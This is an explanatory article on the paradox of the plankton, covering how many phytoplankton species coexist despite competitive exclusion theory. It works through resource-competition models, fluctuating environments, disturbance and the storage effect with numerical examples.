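# The paradox of the plankton and coexistence outside equilibrium

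## The puzzle and the theory it seems to contradict

Phytoplankton are drifting, mostly single-celled organisms that live by photosynthesis in open water. They include diatoms, green algae and cyanobacteria, and most food webs in lakes and seas depend on them. They need light, carbon dioxide and fairly few dissolved nutrients, and dozens of species in the same lake take these from the same water. The principle of competitive exclusion holds that populations which depend on the same few resources cannot all persist, because those that use the resources best will eventually eliminate the others. The paradox of the plankton is the mismatch between this prediction and the number of species in an ordinary lake.

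The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson named the problem in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961). He asked how it is possible for many species to live together in "a relatively isotropic or unstructured environment" while competing for the same materials. He argued that competitive exclusion, if it continued to completion, would leave only one species at equilibrium, the state in which population sizes and resource levels no longer change.

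Hutchinson cited enrichment experiments, in which researchers add nutrients to natural water and see whether the algae grow faster. They showed that natural waters are strikingly short of nutrients, at least in summer, so competition should be severe. If nutrients were plentiful, a species would gain little from being good at finding them, and the puzzle would be milder. Hutchinson also found few places in the water where different species might specialise. Light fades with depth, but turbulence keeps moving cells up and down, so no species can stay within its own narrow range of brightness. The surface film and the spiral currents set up by wind might briefly separate a few kinds of organism.

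### Many species, few resources

A single lake can hold dozens of phytoplankton species. *Investigation of phytoplankton community structure and formation mechanism* found between 8 and 38 species at each sampling site in China's Lake Longhu, with an average of 30. Longer studies give larger numbers. Four lakes near the middle Yangtze each held between 98 and 140 species over most of a year, according to *Phytoplankton in Lakes of Different Nutrient Levels in the Middle Yangtze River*. *Phytoplankton growth regulation by dissolved P and mortality regulation* reports that observers of a mountain lake detected a median of 67 species a year and 252 in all over decades.

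The larger totals overstate the puzzle somewhat. A year's list includes species that bloom in spring and others that bloom in autumn, which may hardly meet. Many species on any list are also very rare. *Fluctuating growth rate and spatial diffusion shape plankton diversity* (Visco, Simoens and colleagues, 2026) notes that in ecosystems generally a few species account for most of the organisms. But the puzzle remains, because thirty species at an average site is already a lot, and some abundant species stay abundant together. *Response of Phytoplankton Communities to Hydrological Pulses and Nutrient Changes* reports that nine species remained dominant in one shallow, nutrient-rich lake in all three years of the study.

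The relevant comparison for these counts is the number of limiting resources, meaning resources whose shortage holds down a population's growth. There are fewer of these than there are things a cell needs. Hutchinson listed more than a dozen chemical elements that phytoplankton take up, most of them in small amounts, but a cell that needs a trace of boron is not short of it if the water contains enough. *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms under different temperatures* lists the most important candidates as nitrogen, phosphorus, silicon, trace elements, vitamins, carbon dioxide and light.

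There is now a large body of ocean experiments like those Hutchinson relied on. Browning and Moore (2023), in *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, compiled tests in which researchers added nutrients to seawater and, after a set time, compared phytoplankton growth with that in untreated samples. Nitrogen was the main limiting nutrient in 39% of the experiments and iron in 32%, while the two limited growth jointly in another 9%. Phosphorus was never the main limiting nutrient, though it sometimes became limiting once others were supplied.

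Other nutrients are often nearly as limiting as the scarcest one, so a patch of ocean may have several that are close to limiting growth. Across the compilation, chlorophyll, the green pigment used as a measure of biomass, grew by an average of 0.03 per day with no added nutrients, 0.20 with one, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three. More limiting nutrients may remain undetected, since only one experiment tested silicic acid on its own and only three tested vitamin B12. Measuring total chlorophyll can also miss species whose growth depends on something else. The number of limiting resources is therefore uncertain, but it would take a great many undiscovered shortages to reach thirty.

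### A model of competition for resources

The standard model has one equation for each population and one for each resource. For n species and k resources it reads:

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ (μᵢ − mᵢ), for each species i from 1 to n

dRⱼ/dt = D (Sⱼ − Rⱼ) − Σᵢ cⱼᵢ μᵢ Nᵢ, for each resource j from 1 to k

μᵢ = the smallest of the k values rᵢ Rⱼ / (Kⱼᵢ + Rⱼ)

In the population equation, Nᵢ is the density of species i and dNᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The term μᵢ is the growth rate per head, and mᵢ is the rate of loss per head through death or being washed out of the lake. A population grows when μᵢ is greater than mᵢ and shrinks when μᵢ is less than mᵢ.

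The resource equation subtracts consumption from supply. Rⱼ is the concentration of resource j in the water, Sⱼ is its concentration in the inflow, and D is the fraction of the water that the inflow replaces each day. cⱼᵢ is the amount of resource j that goes into each new unit of species i, and Σᵢ adds up consumption across all species.

The last line gives the growth rate, which for a single resource follows the Monod function, rR/(K + R). It rises steeply while the resource is scarce and levels off towards a maximum, r, when the resource is plentiful. K is the half-saturation constant, the resource concentration at which a species grows at half its maximum rate. A species with a low K grows well even when the resource is scarce.

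When growth requires several resources, the one scarcest relative to need limits it, so a cell short of phosphate gains nothing from extra nitrate. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, calls such resources essential and cites two experiments in support. In one, a marine alga was grown on limited vitamin B12 and phosphate. In the other, a freshwater green alga was grown on limited phosphate and nitrate. In both, growth depended on the scarcer nutrient.

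The formula for μᵢ includes no terms for the other species. In this model, competitors affect each other only by lowering the resource levels that all of them experience, not by poisoning or crowding one another. Tilman states this as an assumption, and the whole argument for exclusion depends on it.

### One nutrient, one winner

On a single resource, the outcome depends on one number for each species. R* is the resource level at which a species' growth just balances its losses. Setting rR/(K + R) equal to m and solving for R gives

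R* = mK / (r − m)

Suppose species A and species B share one nutrient. Each has a maximum growth rate of 1 per day and a loss rate of 0.25 per day. The half-saturation constant is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, in arbitrary units of concentration. The formula gives an R* of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B.

At first, B is alone in the lake. It multiplies and draws the nutrient down to 0.2, where its growth matches its losses and it stops increasing. Then a few cells of A arrive. At this nutrient level they grow at 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4 per day, or 0.15 per day after losses. As A multiplies, it pushes the nutrient below 0.2, and B begins to shrink. A keeps increasing until the nutrient falls to 0.1. At that level B grows at 0.1/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.143 per day, and loses 0.25, so it shrinks at about 0.107 per day. Its numbers halve roughly every six and a half days, and nothing in the model reverses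 the decline.

The supply concentration S does not appear in the formula for R*. A richer inflow therefore produces a larger population of A but does not help B. Being there first does not help B either.

The same reasoning covers any number of species. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, proved the result for a class of models to which the equations above reduce when washout is the only loss. If the resource is below the lowest R* in the community, every species declines and the resource recovers. Once the resource rises above that level, it stays above it, so the species with the lowest R* can only increase. That species grows until it brings the resource down almost to its own R*, where every rival declines. The proof holds for any growth curve that rises with the resource, provided a single species has the lowest R*.

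### Why k resources support at most k species

With more than one resource, the argument depends on counting equations. At equilibrium, each surviving species' growth must equal its losses, so μᵢ = mᵢ. This gives one equation per species, and the only unknowns are the k resource levels, because μᵢ does not depend on population sizes. Three species on two resources therefore give three equations in two unknowns. The break-even conditions of two species may fix both resource levels, but the third species would break even at those levels only by coincidence. In general, n species can coexist at equilibrium on k resources only if n is no larger than k.

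Even if the coincidence happened, perhaps because evolution makes competitors alike, it would do little to explain lasting coexistence. Two species with exactly the same R* on one nutrient can coexist in any proportion, but nothing restores the original proportion after a disturbance changes it. A long run of disturbances can therefore eliminate one of them. Armstrong and McGehee proved more generally that with fewer resources than species, there can be no equilibrium to which the whole community returns after being disturbed. They stress that such an equilibrium is impossible, not merely improbable.

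k is only an upper limit, and a community may contain far fewer species. A species that can break even on less of both resources than its rival will exclude it. Altieri (2025), in *Les Houches Lectures on Theoretical Ecology*, gives three conditions for two species to share two resources stably. Both species must be able to break even at the same pair of resource levels. The resources must be supplied in proportions that keep both populations above zero. Finally, each species must draw most heavily, relative to its rival, on the resource that most affects its own growth, so that when it becomes common it limits its own growth more than its rival's.

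The counting argument concerns communities at equilibrium, and Armstrong and McGehee conclude that the exclusion principle holds in general only for coexistence at fixed population densities. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, recall that the ecologist Simon Levin extended the limit in 1970 from resources, such as nutrients, to "limiting factors", which can include predators or anything else with an independent effect on per-capita growth. This makes the principle more general but harder to test, because anyone who finds more species than known factors can suspect an overlooked one. Levin thought that identifying the factors in practice would be extremely difficult.

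### Living together and coexisting

A list of species from a water sample shows that they co-occur, meaning that they are present in the same place at the same time, whether or not this will last. In the worked example, B co-occurs with A for weeks as B declines toward extinction. Stable coexistence also requires that each species tend to recover when it becomes rare. The paradox is strongest if plankton species coexist stably, but a species count cannot show that they do.

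Hutchinson pointed to the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut, where the remains of the same dominant diatoms recur over centuries or millennia. He thought it unreasonable to explain such regularity by repeated recolonisation from outside. But his own arithmetic shows how long a species can last with no tendency to recover from rarity. At one cell per litre, the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre holds a billion cells of a species, although an observer using ordinary methods would hardly notice them. If each cell is as likely to die as to divide, the chance that the species has died out reaches 1% only after some 220 million generations, which for most phytoplankton is more than a million years. A steady disadvantage would eliminate the species far sooner. At a net loss of 0.001 per day, the same billion cells would dwindle to one in under sixty years. The Linsley Pond record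 is therefore good evidence that none of those diatoms was at a steady disadvantage, unless new arrivals kept replenishing them, but weaker evidence that any of them would have recovered from rarity.

Ecologists use a species' growth rate when rare, also called the invasion growth rate, to find out whether it would recover from low numbers. This is its long-run average growth rate per head when it is scarce and its competitors are established. In the model, it is the average of μᵢ − mᵢ over time, with resources at the levels the competitors produce. Species A's growth rate when rare is 0.15 per day against B, and B's is −0.107 per day against A. Only A can invade, so the two do not coexist.

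Johnson and Hastings (2022) explain in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* that a species must be able to recover from rarity to persist, because environmental fluctuations will eventually make any species scarce. Two competitors coexist if each has a positive growth rate when it is rare and the other is established, a result that *Permanence via invasion graphs* traces back to the 1960s.

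Johnson and Hastings show that in larger communities, a positive growth rate when rare for every species is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence. It is not necessary because some populations need a minimum density to grow. They may persist while common, even though they could not recover from rarity. A model of three competitors that Armstrong and McGehee describe shows why it is not sufficient. In any pair, one species eliminates the other, and the third can always invade the winner. Yet the three populations fluctuate so widely that each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to extinction. The growth rate when rare remains the best single guide to whether a species will last, but it is not conclusive.

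It also assumes that a long-run average exists. Johnson and Hastings point out that there may be no such average when the environment changes strongly in one direction. Slow change is less of a problem. They estimate that phytoplankton can invade a lake within a couple of years, while a changing climate takes decades to alter competition appreciably, so one can treat conditions as steady during an invasion.

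### What exclusion takes for granted

Competitive exclusion follows mathematically from its premises, so Hutchinson reasoned that wherever it doesn't occur, at least one premise must be false. Ecologists can then use the theory to find out which, and each proposed solution to the paradox drops a different premise.

One premise is that there are few limiting factors and that species interact only through them. Hutchinson allowed that predators, or vitamins which some species release and others need, could support a few more species, but he doubted that they could account for tens. In *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox*, Behrenfeld, O'Malley and colleagues (2021) argue that direct competition is unlikely because phytoplankton cells usually float so far apart that the zones they deplete of nutrients rarely overlap. In the model, however, even distant cells compete if their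 combined uptake lowers the nutrient concentration around all of them.

The model also assumes that the water is fully mixed, so each resource has the same concentration everywhere. If patches of water differ and exchange their contents slowly, a species that loses in one patch may win in another.

The theory also assumes that competing populations reach equilibrium. The equations for several resources do not guarantee this, even in a constant environment, and the limit of k species does not apply to populations that keep fluctuating.

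Exclusion also needs enough time. The mathematics describes where a community ends up, but a species with a slight disadvantage may take a very long time to disappear.

Finally, conditions must stay constant. In the equations, r, K, m, S and D are fixed, but real lakes warm, cool, mix and stratify every year. This was the premise Hutchinson most wanted to give up. He thought the seasons change a lake before any one species can finish excluding the rest.

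## Why a changing environment does not by itself prevent exclusion

Hutchinson first proposed in 1941 that phytoplankton stay diverse because they never reach equilibrium. In 1961 he compared the time a species would need to replace a competitor almost completely under constant conditions with the time the environment takes to change significantly, for example from one season to the next. He distinguished three cases, according to which time is longer.

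### Hutchinson's three cases

When exclusion is much faster than environmental change, the better competitor wins before conditions shift. Hutchinson thought this applied to laboratory animals in controlled conditions, and conceivably to fast-breeding bacteria in fairly constant natural environments.

When exclusion is much slower than environmental change, competitors live through many changes before one of them wins. Exclusion still happens, but each competitor has to be able to live alone across the full range of conditions. Hutchinson's examples were animals that live for several years, such as birds and mammals.

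When exclusion takes about as long as the environment takes to change, the community never reaches equilibrium. Hutchinson expected this of most organisms whose generations last days or weeks, including plankton and insects that breed several times a year. In the earlier example of two species sharing one nutrient, B takes about 65 days to fall a thousandfold once A has taken over. By then a temperate lake may well have passed from summer into autumn.

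Hutchinson thought the three cases also explained why biologists disagreed about competitive exclusion. Its main supporters worked on laboratory animals or wild vertebrates, while its main critics studied insects in the field.

Hutchinson also had some indirect evidence. A formula by the ecologist Robert MacArthur predicts how common each species should be at equilibrium. It fitted birds well, but not the diatoms of a Danish lake, where the most common species were more common than predicted and the rest were rarer. A changing environment that temporarily favoured one species could produce this pattern, but Hutchinson acknowledged that a patchwork of different habitats could too.

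Chance extinction troubled Hutchinson most. If a variable environment controls competition among many species, some of them should die out by bad luck. He concluded from the long diatom record in the sediments of Linsley Pond that such extinctions were unimportant, at least in some lakes.

### Why competition cancels out

Hutchinson's argument is incomplete because a community that never reaches equilibrium may still be losing species, and he noted that competition can continue throughout. Chesson and Huntly (1997), in *The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions*, argued that fluctuations can favour coexistence only if they create opportunities that different species can exploit at different times or places. In the simplest models of competition, fluctuations create no such opportunities.

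These models treat growth as an environmental response minus a competitive response:

d(ln Nᵢ)/dt = Eᵢ(t) − bᵢ F(t)

The left side is the growth rate per head of species i. Eᵢ(t) is what that rate would be at time t without competition, given conditions such as temperature and light. F(t) is a competitive factor that all the species share, such as how much their combined uptake has lowered a nutrient. The constant bᵢ is how much each unit of F reduces the growth rate of species i.

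Let A be species 1 and B be species 2, and suppose at first that they are equally sensitive to competition, with b = 1 for both. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives the change in their relative abundance:

d ln(N₁/N₂)/dt = E₁(t) − E₂(t)

F cancels out because competition reduces both growth rates by the same amount at every moment, even though it may be fierce in August and weak in March. Over a long period, the logarithm of the ratio of A to B therefore changes by the average difference between their environmental responses, multiplied by the time elapsed. If A has the higher average response, the ratio rises without limit. A cannot increase without limit in a finite lake, so B must decline toward zero.

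If the species differ in sensitivity, F still cancels once each equation is divided by its own b:

d/dt [(ln N₁)/b₁ − (ln N₂)/b₂] = E₁(t)/b₁ − E₂(t)/b₂

The species with the higher average of E/b wins. The growth rate when rare leads to the same conclusion. When A is established, its own growth averages zero, so F must average Ē₁/b₁, where the bar marks a long-run average. A rare B then grows at an average rate of

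Ē₂ − b₂Ē₁/b₁ = b₂ (Ē₂/b₂ − Ē₁/b₁)

The bracket has the opposite sign when A is rare and B is established. At most one species can invade, so the two cannot coexist stably. The result depends only on the averages, and the length of the seasons does not affect it.

The ecologist Jeremy Fox discusses this result in *Is Hutchinson's zombie idea about coexistence not a zombie after all?!* (2011), a post on the website of the journal Oikos. He writes that if an environment favours one competitor 51% of the time and the other 49%, the second will eventually disappear, however often conditions switch. This assumes that the environment favours each species equally strongly. Fox adds that, similarly, the type with the highest geometric mean fitness wins in models of natural selection. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of growth, as the equations above do.

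Hutchinson had already accepted that birds and mammals compete across the whole range of conditions they live through, and in these models plankton do too.

### Warm spells and cool spells

Suppose that A's growth rate is 0.10 per day higher than B's in warm weather and 0.08 per day lower in cool weather, and that warm and cool spells are equally long. Averaged over a full cycle, A's growth rate is 0.01 per day higher than B's.

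| Length of each spell | A's gain on B in a warm spell | A's loss to B in a cool spell | Net gain per cycle | Cycles in 690 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.11-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.02-fold | 345 |
| 10 days | 2.72-fold | 2.23-fold | 1.22-fold | 34.5 |
| 30 days | 20.1-fold | 11.0-fold | 1.82-fold | 11.5 |

A thousandfold change in the ratio changes its natural logarithm by about 6.9. At 0.01 per day, this takes about 690 days for every row of the table. Longer spells produce larger swings along the way, but B's average rate of decline is the same.

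In constant warmth, B would fall a thousandfold relative to A in 69 days. With the cool spells, this takes 690 days, because they undo most of what A gains in the warm ones. It would take just as long in steady, lukewarm weather that gave A an advantage of 0.01 per day, so the alternation itself does not add to the delay.

The review *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* still presents Hutchinson's argument in its original form: if the environment changes before competition drives a species extinct, the community never reaches equilibrium and its species can escape exclusion. In the example, the weather changes long before B is gone and the community never reaches equilibrium, but B still disappears.

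### Random weather

Real weather alternates less regularly. Suppose instead that each ten-day spell is equally likely to be warm or cool, whatever came before. The logarithm of the ratio of A to B then rises by 1.0 or falls by 0.8 in each spell, which is an average gain of 0.1, plus or minus a random 0.9.

Random gains and losses partly offset each other, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of spells. After n spells, the logarithm has changed by 0.1n on average, with a typical departure of 0.9√n in either direction. After nine spells, the average change is 0.9 and the typical departure is 2.7, so luck matters more than A's advantage. After 81 spells, both are 8.1. After 900 spells, or about 25 years, the average change is 90 and the typical departure is only 27.

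Species A therefore outcompetes the other if both last long enough. Before that, a run of warm or cool spells can reduce either species to very low numbers. On average, one species disappears sooner than it would if warm and cool spells alternated regularly, and sometimes that species is A.

Species with equal average growth rates also cannot coexist indefinitely when the environment varies at random, because nothing in the model tends to restore their original ratio. If A gained 0.09 per day in warm spells and lost 0.09 per day in cool ones, regular alternation would keep the two species together indefinitely. With random spells, the typical imbalance reaches a thousandfold after about 59 spells, which is less than two years.

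Random weather threatens a species far more than the independent deaths of single cells in Hutchinson's calculation, because it affects all the cells of a species at once. In the example with equal averages, a billionfold imbalance becomes typical after about 530 spells, or less than 15 years.

The required time depends strongly on how much the species differ in their responses to the weather. If the differences were a tenth as large, it would take a hundred times as long, or about 1,450 years. The Linsley Pond diatoms persisted for centuries or millennia, so their record is better evidence against the idea that random weather alone drove their numbers than against the idea that independent deaths alone did. Something probably helped them recover from low numbers, unless their responses to the weather were very similar or new cells kept arriving from elsewhere.

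### Can disturbance keep competitors together?

Storms, floods and grazing animals can also interrupt competition by killing many organisms at once. In *A General Hypothesis of Species Diversity*, Huston (1979) proposed that communities differ in diversity mainly because competitors displace one another at different speeds. He argued that most communities never reach equilibrium because disturbances repeatedly reduce their populations. Diversity can then settle at a level that depends on how fast displacement happens and how often populations are reduced. He expected that where disturbances are rare, fast-growing populations would exclude one another sooner and leave fewer species. Differences in competitive ability or resource use might not matter much.

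The linear model supports part of this claim. Suppose A and B would each grow at 0.5 per day without competition, but competition reduces B's growth rate by 20% more than it reduces A's. Once A is established, competition lowers A's growth rate by 0.5 per day and B's by 0.6. B therefore declines at 0.1 per day and falls a thousandfold in 69 days.

Now suppose a flood flushes out 90% of both species every ten days. This lowers each species' growth rate by an average of 0.23 per day, leaving 0.27. Competition is weaker because A's population no longer stays large enough to cancel its full growth rate of 0.5. Competition now lowers A's growth rate by an average of 0.27 and B's by about 0.324, so B shrinks at 0.054 per day and takes about 128 days to fall a thousandfold. With a flood every five days, that fall takes more than two years, and with a flood every four days, both species die out.

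Disturbance in this example slows B's decline considerably but never reverses it. The floods weaken competition, but they also reduce B's growth, so B is less able to withstand the competition that remains. Chesson and Huntly made this point about harsh conditions in general. Ecologists had focused on how such conditions reduce competition and had neglected how they directly reduce growth. With both effects included, harshness alone does not make coexistence more likely.

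Even the delay depends on how the species differ. In the example, B's only disadvantage is that it is more sensitive to competition, which matters less when competition is weak. If A instead grew faster than B and both were equally sensitive to competition, floods that removed the same share of each would not slow B's decline relative to A.

### The intermediate disturbance hypothesis

Huston's argument is closely related to the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which predicts that diversity is highest when disturbance is neither very rare nor very frequent. The ecologist Joseph Connell named the hypothesis in 1978 in a review of tropical forests and coral reefs. His main example was a Ugandan forest where the number of tree species rose as the forest grew, then fell as it matured. Some disturbance lets young-forest species return to mature forest, but too much eliminates species that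 cannot tolerate it.

Similar ideas guided Sousa's (1979) study of seaweeds on boulders in southern California, *Disturbance in Marine Intertidal Boulder Fields*. Winter waves overturn small boulders more often than large ones, so the amount of disturbance differs between neighbouring boulders. Sousa found that these disturbances open up space, interrupt the usual succession of species and determine local diversity. The shore has an advantage over open water because each boulder keeps its own community and can be at a different stage of succession from the next.

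Fox argued in 2013 that ecologists should abandon the intermediate disturbance hypothesis because its empirical support was mixed and several of the usual explanations for it were faulty. Sheil and Burslem (2013), in *Defining and defending Connell's intermediate disturbance hypothesis*, accepted the criticisms but denied that they applied to Connell. They argued that his hypothesis concerned organisms fixed in one place, in communities where some species colonise open ground well and others compete well. Fox agrees that this trade-off can produce stable coexistence and a peak in diversity at intermediate disturbance. Sheil and Burslem also pointed out that Connell and Huston had both considered their ideas distinct.

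In a reply printed with their letter, Fox pointed out that Connell had called Huston's model an extension of Connell's own hypothesis, and that textbooks commonly treat the ideas together. He added that models of the trade-off between colonising and competing differ greatly and do not all predict a peak. He worried that defending the name would help the faulty explanations persist. The two sides agree about which mechanisms work, so their disagreement is mostly about what to call the hypothesis. The narrow definition helps little with plankton, because cells drifting in mixed water do not occupy separate patches of ground.

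Field data cannot easily settle whether disturbance prevents exclusion. Sheil and Burslem cite a summary in which 46% of the evidence supported the hypothesis, and note that researchers may miss a peak in diversity if they sample only one side of it. Miller, Roxburgh and Shea (2011), in *How frequency and intensity shape diversity-disturbance relationships*, showed that one simple model can produce several patterns, depending on which aspect of disturbance is varied. A peak could arise because species coexist stably at intermediate disturbance, or because exclusion there is slow and many of the losing species have not yet disappeared.

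Huston (2014) rejected the criticism in *Disturbance, productivity, and species diversity*, arguing that critics had tested the effect of disturbance separately from that of productivity, although the two hypotheses are connected. In *Evolution of the equilibrium concept* (2015), he objected to dismissing models that predict natural differences in diversity well merely because they lack a mechanism for long-term coexistence at equilibrium. This is a fair defence of a theory about how many species are present at a given time, but it does not show that any of them will last. *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, a report of experiments on water fleas, accordingly describes the hypothesis as one about communities whose coexistence is "only temporary".

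Disturbance can prevent exclusion rather than just delay it, but only in combination with another mechanism. *The intermediate disturbance hypothesis* (Roxburgh, Shea and Wilson, 2004) compared three models, two with disturbance in space and one with disturbance only in time. All three produced coexistence at intermediate disturbance. The paper attributed this to at least two mechanisms, the storage effect and relative nonlinearity, which depend on departures from the additive and linear assumptions.

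### Which assumptions have to fail

The cancellation assumes that each species' growth falls in a straight line as the competitive factor rises. If the response is curved, average growth depends on how much the factor fluctuates as well as on its average. The competition terms still cancel if both species have the same curve, or curves that are exact multiples of each other, but not if the curves differ in shape. Monod curves with different half-saturation constants differ in shape, so the cancellation fails in the standard model of nutrient competition.

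The cancellation also requires additivity, meaning that a change in the environment alters growth by the same amount whether competition is strong or weak. Additivity fails if, for instance, warm weather helps a species more when nutrients are plentiful.

Both results also assume a single shared competitive factor. With several factors, species can coexist even in a constant environment. The seasons may also change how strongly species compete. In *Two species competition in a periodic environment*, Cushing let all the coefficients of a classic two-species model, including those for the strength of competition, vary periodically. He found solutions in which both species persist over a range of average growth rates, so coexistence did not depend on an exact balance.

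Fluctuations can help species coexist only if there is a departure from linearity or additivity. Such a departure does not guarantee coexistence, because it can also favour the species that was already winning. Fluctuations produce stable coexistence only if they make each species' growth rate positive when it is rare.

A model by Chris Klausmeier shows how easily additivity can fail. Fox describes it in his post as a challenge to his own criticism of Hutchinson. Two species, A and B, share one nutrient, which returns to the water as soon as a cell dies. They have the same constant death rate, and each takes up the nutrient at a rate proportional to the nutrient's concentration. The environment switches between a state in which A takes up the nutrient faster and one in which B does. Klausmeier tested whether each species could increase when rare.

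When the environment switched very often, one species excluded the other unless each had the advantage exactly half the time. With slower switching, both could persist even if one had the advantage somewhat more of the time. When switching was very slow, the species at a disadvantage became so rare before conditions changed that it would in practice have died out.

This looks like Hutchinson's intermediate time scale, and at first it seemed to contradict Chesson and Huntly. According to an update to the post, Fox and Klausmeier had found a subtle source of nonadditivity in the model. One such source is visible in the growth rate, aR − m, where R is the nutrient concentration, m is the death rate and a is the uptake rate, which changes with the environment. Because a multiplies R, faster uptake increases growth more when nutrient is plentiful.

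Suppose m is 0.2 per day and a is 0.5 for the species with the advantage and 0.4 for the other. When A is common and has the advantage, it draws the nutrient down to 0.4, and a rare B shrinks at 0.04 per day. When the advantage passes to B, A can no longer keep the nutrient as low, so the concentration rises to 0.5 and B grows at 0.05 per day. With equal time in each state, B gains an average of 0.005 per day while it is rare. The same is true of A when B is common, so the two coexist. They also coexist if the times are unequal, as long as neither has the advantage for more than about 56% of the time.

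The environment must switch slowly enough for the nutrient level to respond. Otherwise, the concentration stays near 0.444, and B's gains and losses cancel exactly. But if the environment switches too slowly, B may not survive its bad spells. At a loss of 0.04 per day, a billion cells fall to one in about 520 days.

The intermediate time scale therefore matters in this model, but for a reason that Hutchinson's argument did not include. Populations do not always have to change at an intermediate speed to coexist. In *The effects of dynamical rates on species coexistence in a variable environment*, Li and Chesson (2012) simulated consumers whose resources have their own dynamics. In their simulations, seasonal variation could promote coexistence, most strongly when resources responded quickly. Slow changes in the consumers' populations also helped, contrary to Hutchinson's prediction. A resource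 that responds fast enough can become scarce whenever the common species feeds heavily, even if that species' numbers have hardly changed.

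## How fluctuating conditions can keep competitors together

Fluctuations over time can help a rare species recover in two main ways. The storage effect requires competition to reduce a species' growth more in good conditions than in bad ones, so that the effects of environment and competition are not additive. Relative nonlinearity requires species to have growth responses with differently shaped curves. Schreiber (2021) credits the ecologist Peter Chesson with developing the theory of both in a series of articles beginning in 1981.

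### The storage effect

When conditions favour a common species, its large population takes up more nutrient, which intensifies competition and tends to limit the species' gains. A rare species can benefit more from conditions that favour it because its few cells hardly change the nutrient level.

The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* lists three requirements for the effect. Species must respond differently to the environment. Competition must be strongest when conditions favour the common species. Finally, something must buffer populations in bad times so that they do not lose everything they gained in good ones.

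A small change to the additive model includes all three. Let the growth rate per head be

r = E − C + γEC

E is the growth rate that the environment would allow without competition, C is the reduction due to competition, and γ (gamma) is the strength of their interaction. If γ is zero, competition cancels out as before. If γ is negative, each unit of competition reduces growth by 1 + |γ|E units. This reduction is smaller when conditions are poor and E is low, which is the buffering effect.

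The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time. With bars for long-run averages, average growth is therefore

r̄ = Ē − C̄ + γĒC̄ + γ cov(E, C)

Suppose species A is established and B is rare. Both experience the same C and have the same γ and the same Ē. A's average growth is zero, because an established population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. Subtracting A's equation from B's leaves

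r̄_B = |γ| [cov(E_A, C) − cov(E_B, C)]

When B is rare, it grows if competition follows A's good times more closely than it follows B's. The same reasoning applies with the letters exchanged when A is rare. The advantage disappears if γ is zero, if both species respond identically to the environment, or if competition does not follow the environment. If γ were positive, fluctuations would harm the rare species. If B's average response Ē is lower than A's, B grows only if the covariance term is large enough to make up the difference.

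Klausmeier's nutrient model works in this way. In the earlier example, A was common, growth was aR − 0.2 per day, and both the uptake rate a and the nutrient level R averaged 0.45. Let u be the amount by which a species' uptake rate exceeds its average, and s the amount by which the nutrient falls short of its average. Growth is then

(0.45 + u)(0.45 − s) − 0.2 = 0.0025 + 0.45u − 0.45s − us

Since u and s each average zero, only their product, us, affects long-run growth. For A, u and s are both 0.05 in one state and both −0.05 in the other, so us is always 0.0025 and A's average growth is zero. For B, u and s have opposite signs, so us is always −0.0025. B's gain of 0.005 per day is the difference between the two covariances.

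### The lottery model

Chesson and Robert Warner analysed a simple model of the storage effect in 1981. Two species share a habitat with a fixed number of places, each held by one adult. Every year a fraction d of the adults die, and the young of both species compete for the vacated places. Each place goes to a young individual at random, so each species wins places in proportion to its share of the young.

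When B is rare, nearly all the young belong to A. Each year B keeps a fraction 1 − d of its adults and wins d × q new places per adult, where q is B's birth rate divided by A's. Its yearly growth factor is

(1 − d) + d × q

Suppose q, the ratio of B's birth rate to A's, alternates between 2 and 1/4 from year to year. When A is the rare species, its relative birth rate is the inverse, 1/2 in one year and 4 in the next.

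| Rare species | Adult death rate d | Growth factor in B's good year | Growth factor in A's good year | Change over two years | Mean log growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.02-fold | +0.010 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.44-fold | +0.182 |
| B | 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.50-fold | −0.347 |
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00-fold | +0.347 |

With d = 0.2, each species increases when rare, so they coexist even though B is the worse competitor on average. B's relative birth rates multiply to 1/2 over two years, equivalent to a steady rate of about 0.71. At that steady rate, B would shrink by about 6% a year, and A would exclude it.

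Alternating good and bad years keep B from being excluded because surviving adults limit its losses. Even if none of its young found a place in a bad year, 80% of its adults would survive to the next year. While B is rare, its gains in a good year have no such limit. With d = 1, no adults survive, so B's growth depends only on its birth rate relative to A's. The environment and competition then have additive effects on the logarithm of B's growth, and B is excluded. Near q = 1, the interaction between the environment and competition has strength −d(1 − d), which is zero when every adult dies each year. It is also zero when none die, because no places open up.

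Coexistence in this example is not very robust. B can invade only if fewer than a third of adults die each year. With d = 0.2, B's bad-year birth rate must also be more than a sixth of A's. Where B persists, it holds only about 8% to 9% of the places, and a thousandfold recovery from rarity would take about 700 years.

### Does the storage effect need storage?

The name "storage effect" suggests a species that waits for better times in some durable form. The University of Arizona page attributes buffering over time to long-lived stages that changing conditions hardly affect, such as the adults of many species, or the dormant seeds and eggs of short-lived ones. Dormancy can help species coexist, according to the title of a paper by Jones, Bundus and colleagues, *Dormancy promotes coexistence in fluctuating environments*.

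But in *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022), Johnson and Hastings call the conventional "wait it out" interpretation imprecise. They emphasise instead that rare species can take better advantage of a good environment, because they do not create strong competition for themselves. Klausmeier's model supports this, since its cells have no resting stage and the buffering comes entirely from the way uptake rate multiplies nutrient concentration. The storage effect could therefore operate even among phytoplankton species that never form resting cells.

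Competition must also respond to the environment before conditions change. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect*, divide the covariance ingredient into two requirements. The environment must affect competition, and the environment's effects must not change too quickly. These requirements explain why the storage effect can help annual plants coexist when their germination rates fluctuate, but not when their seed yields do. Higher germination increases competition among seedlings in the same year, whereas a large seed crop increases competition only in the next growing season, when conditions may favour another species.

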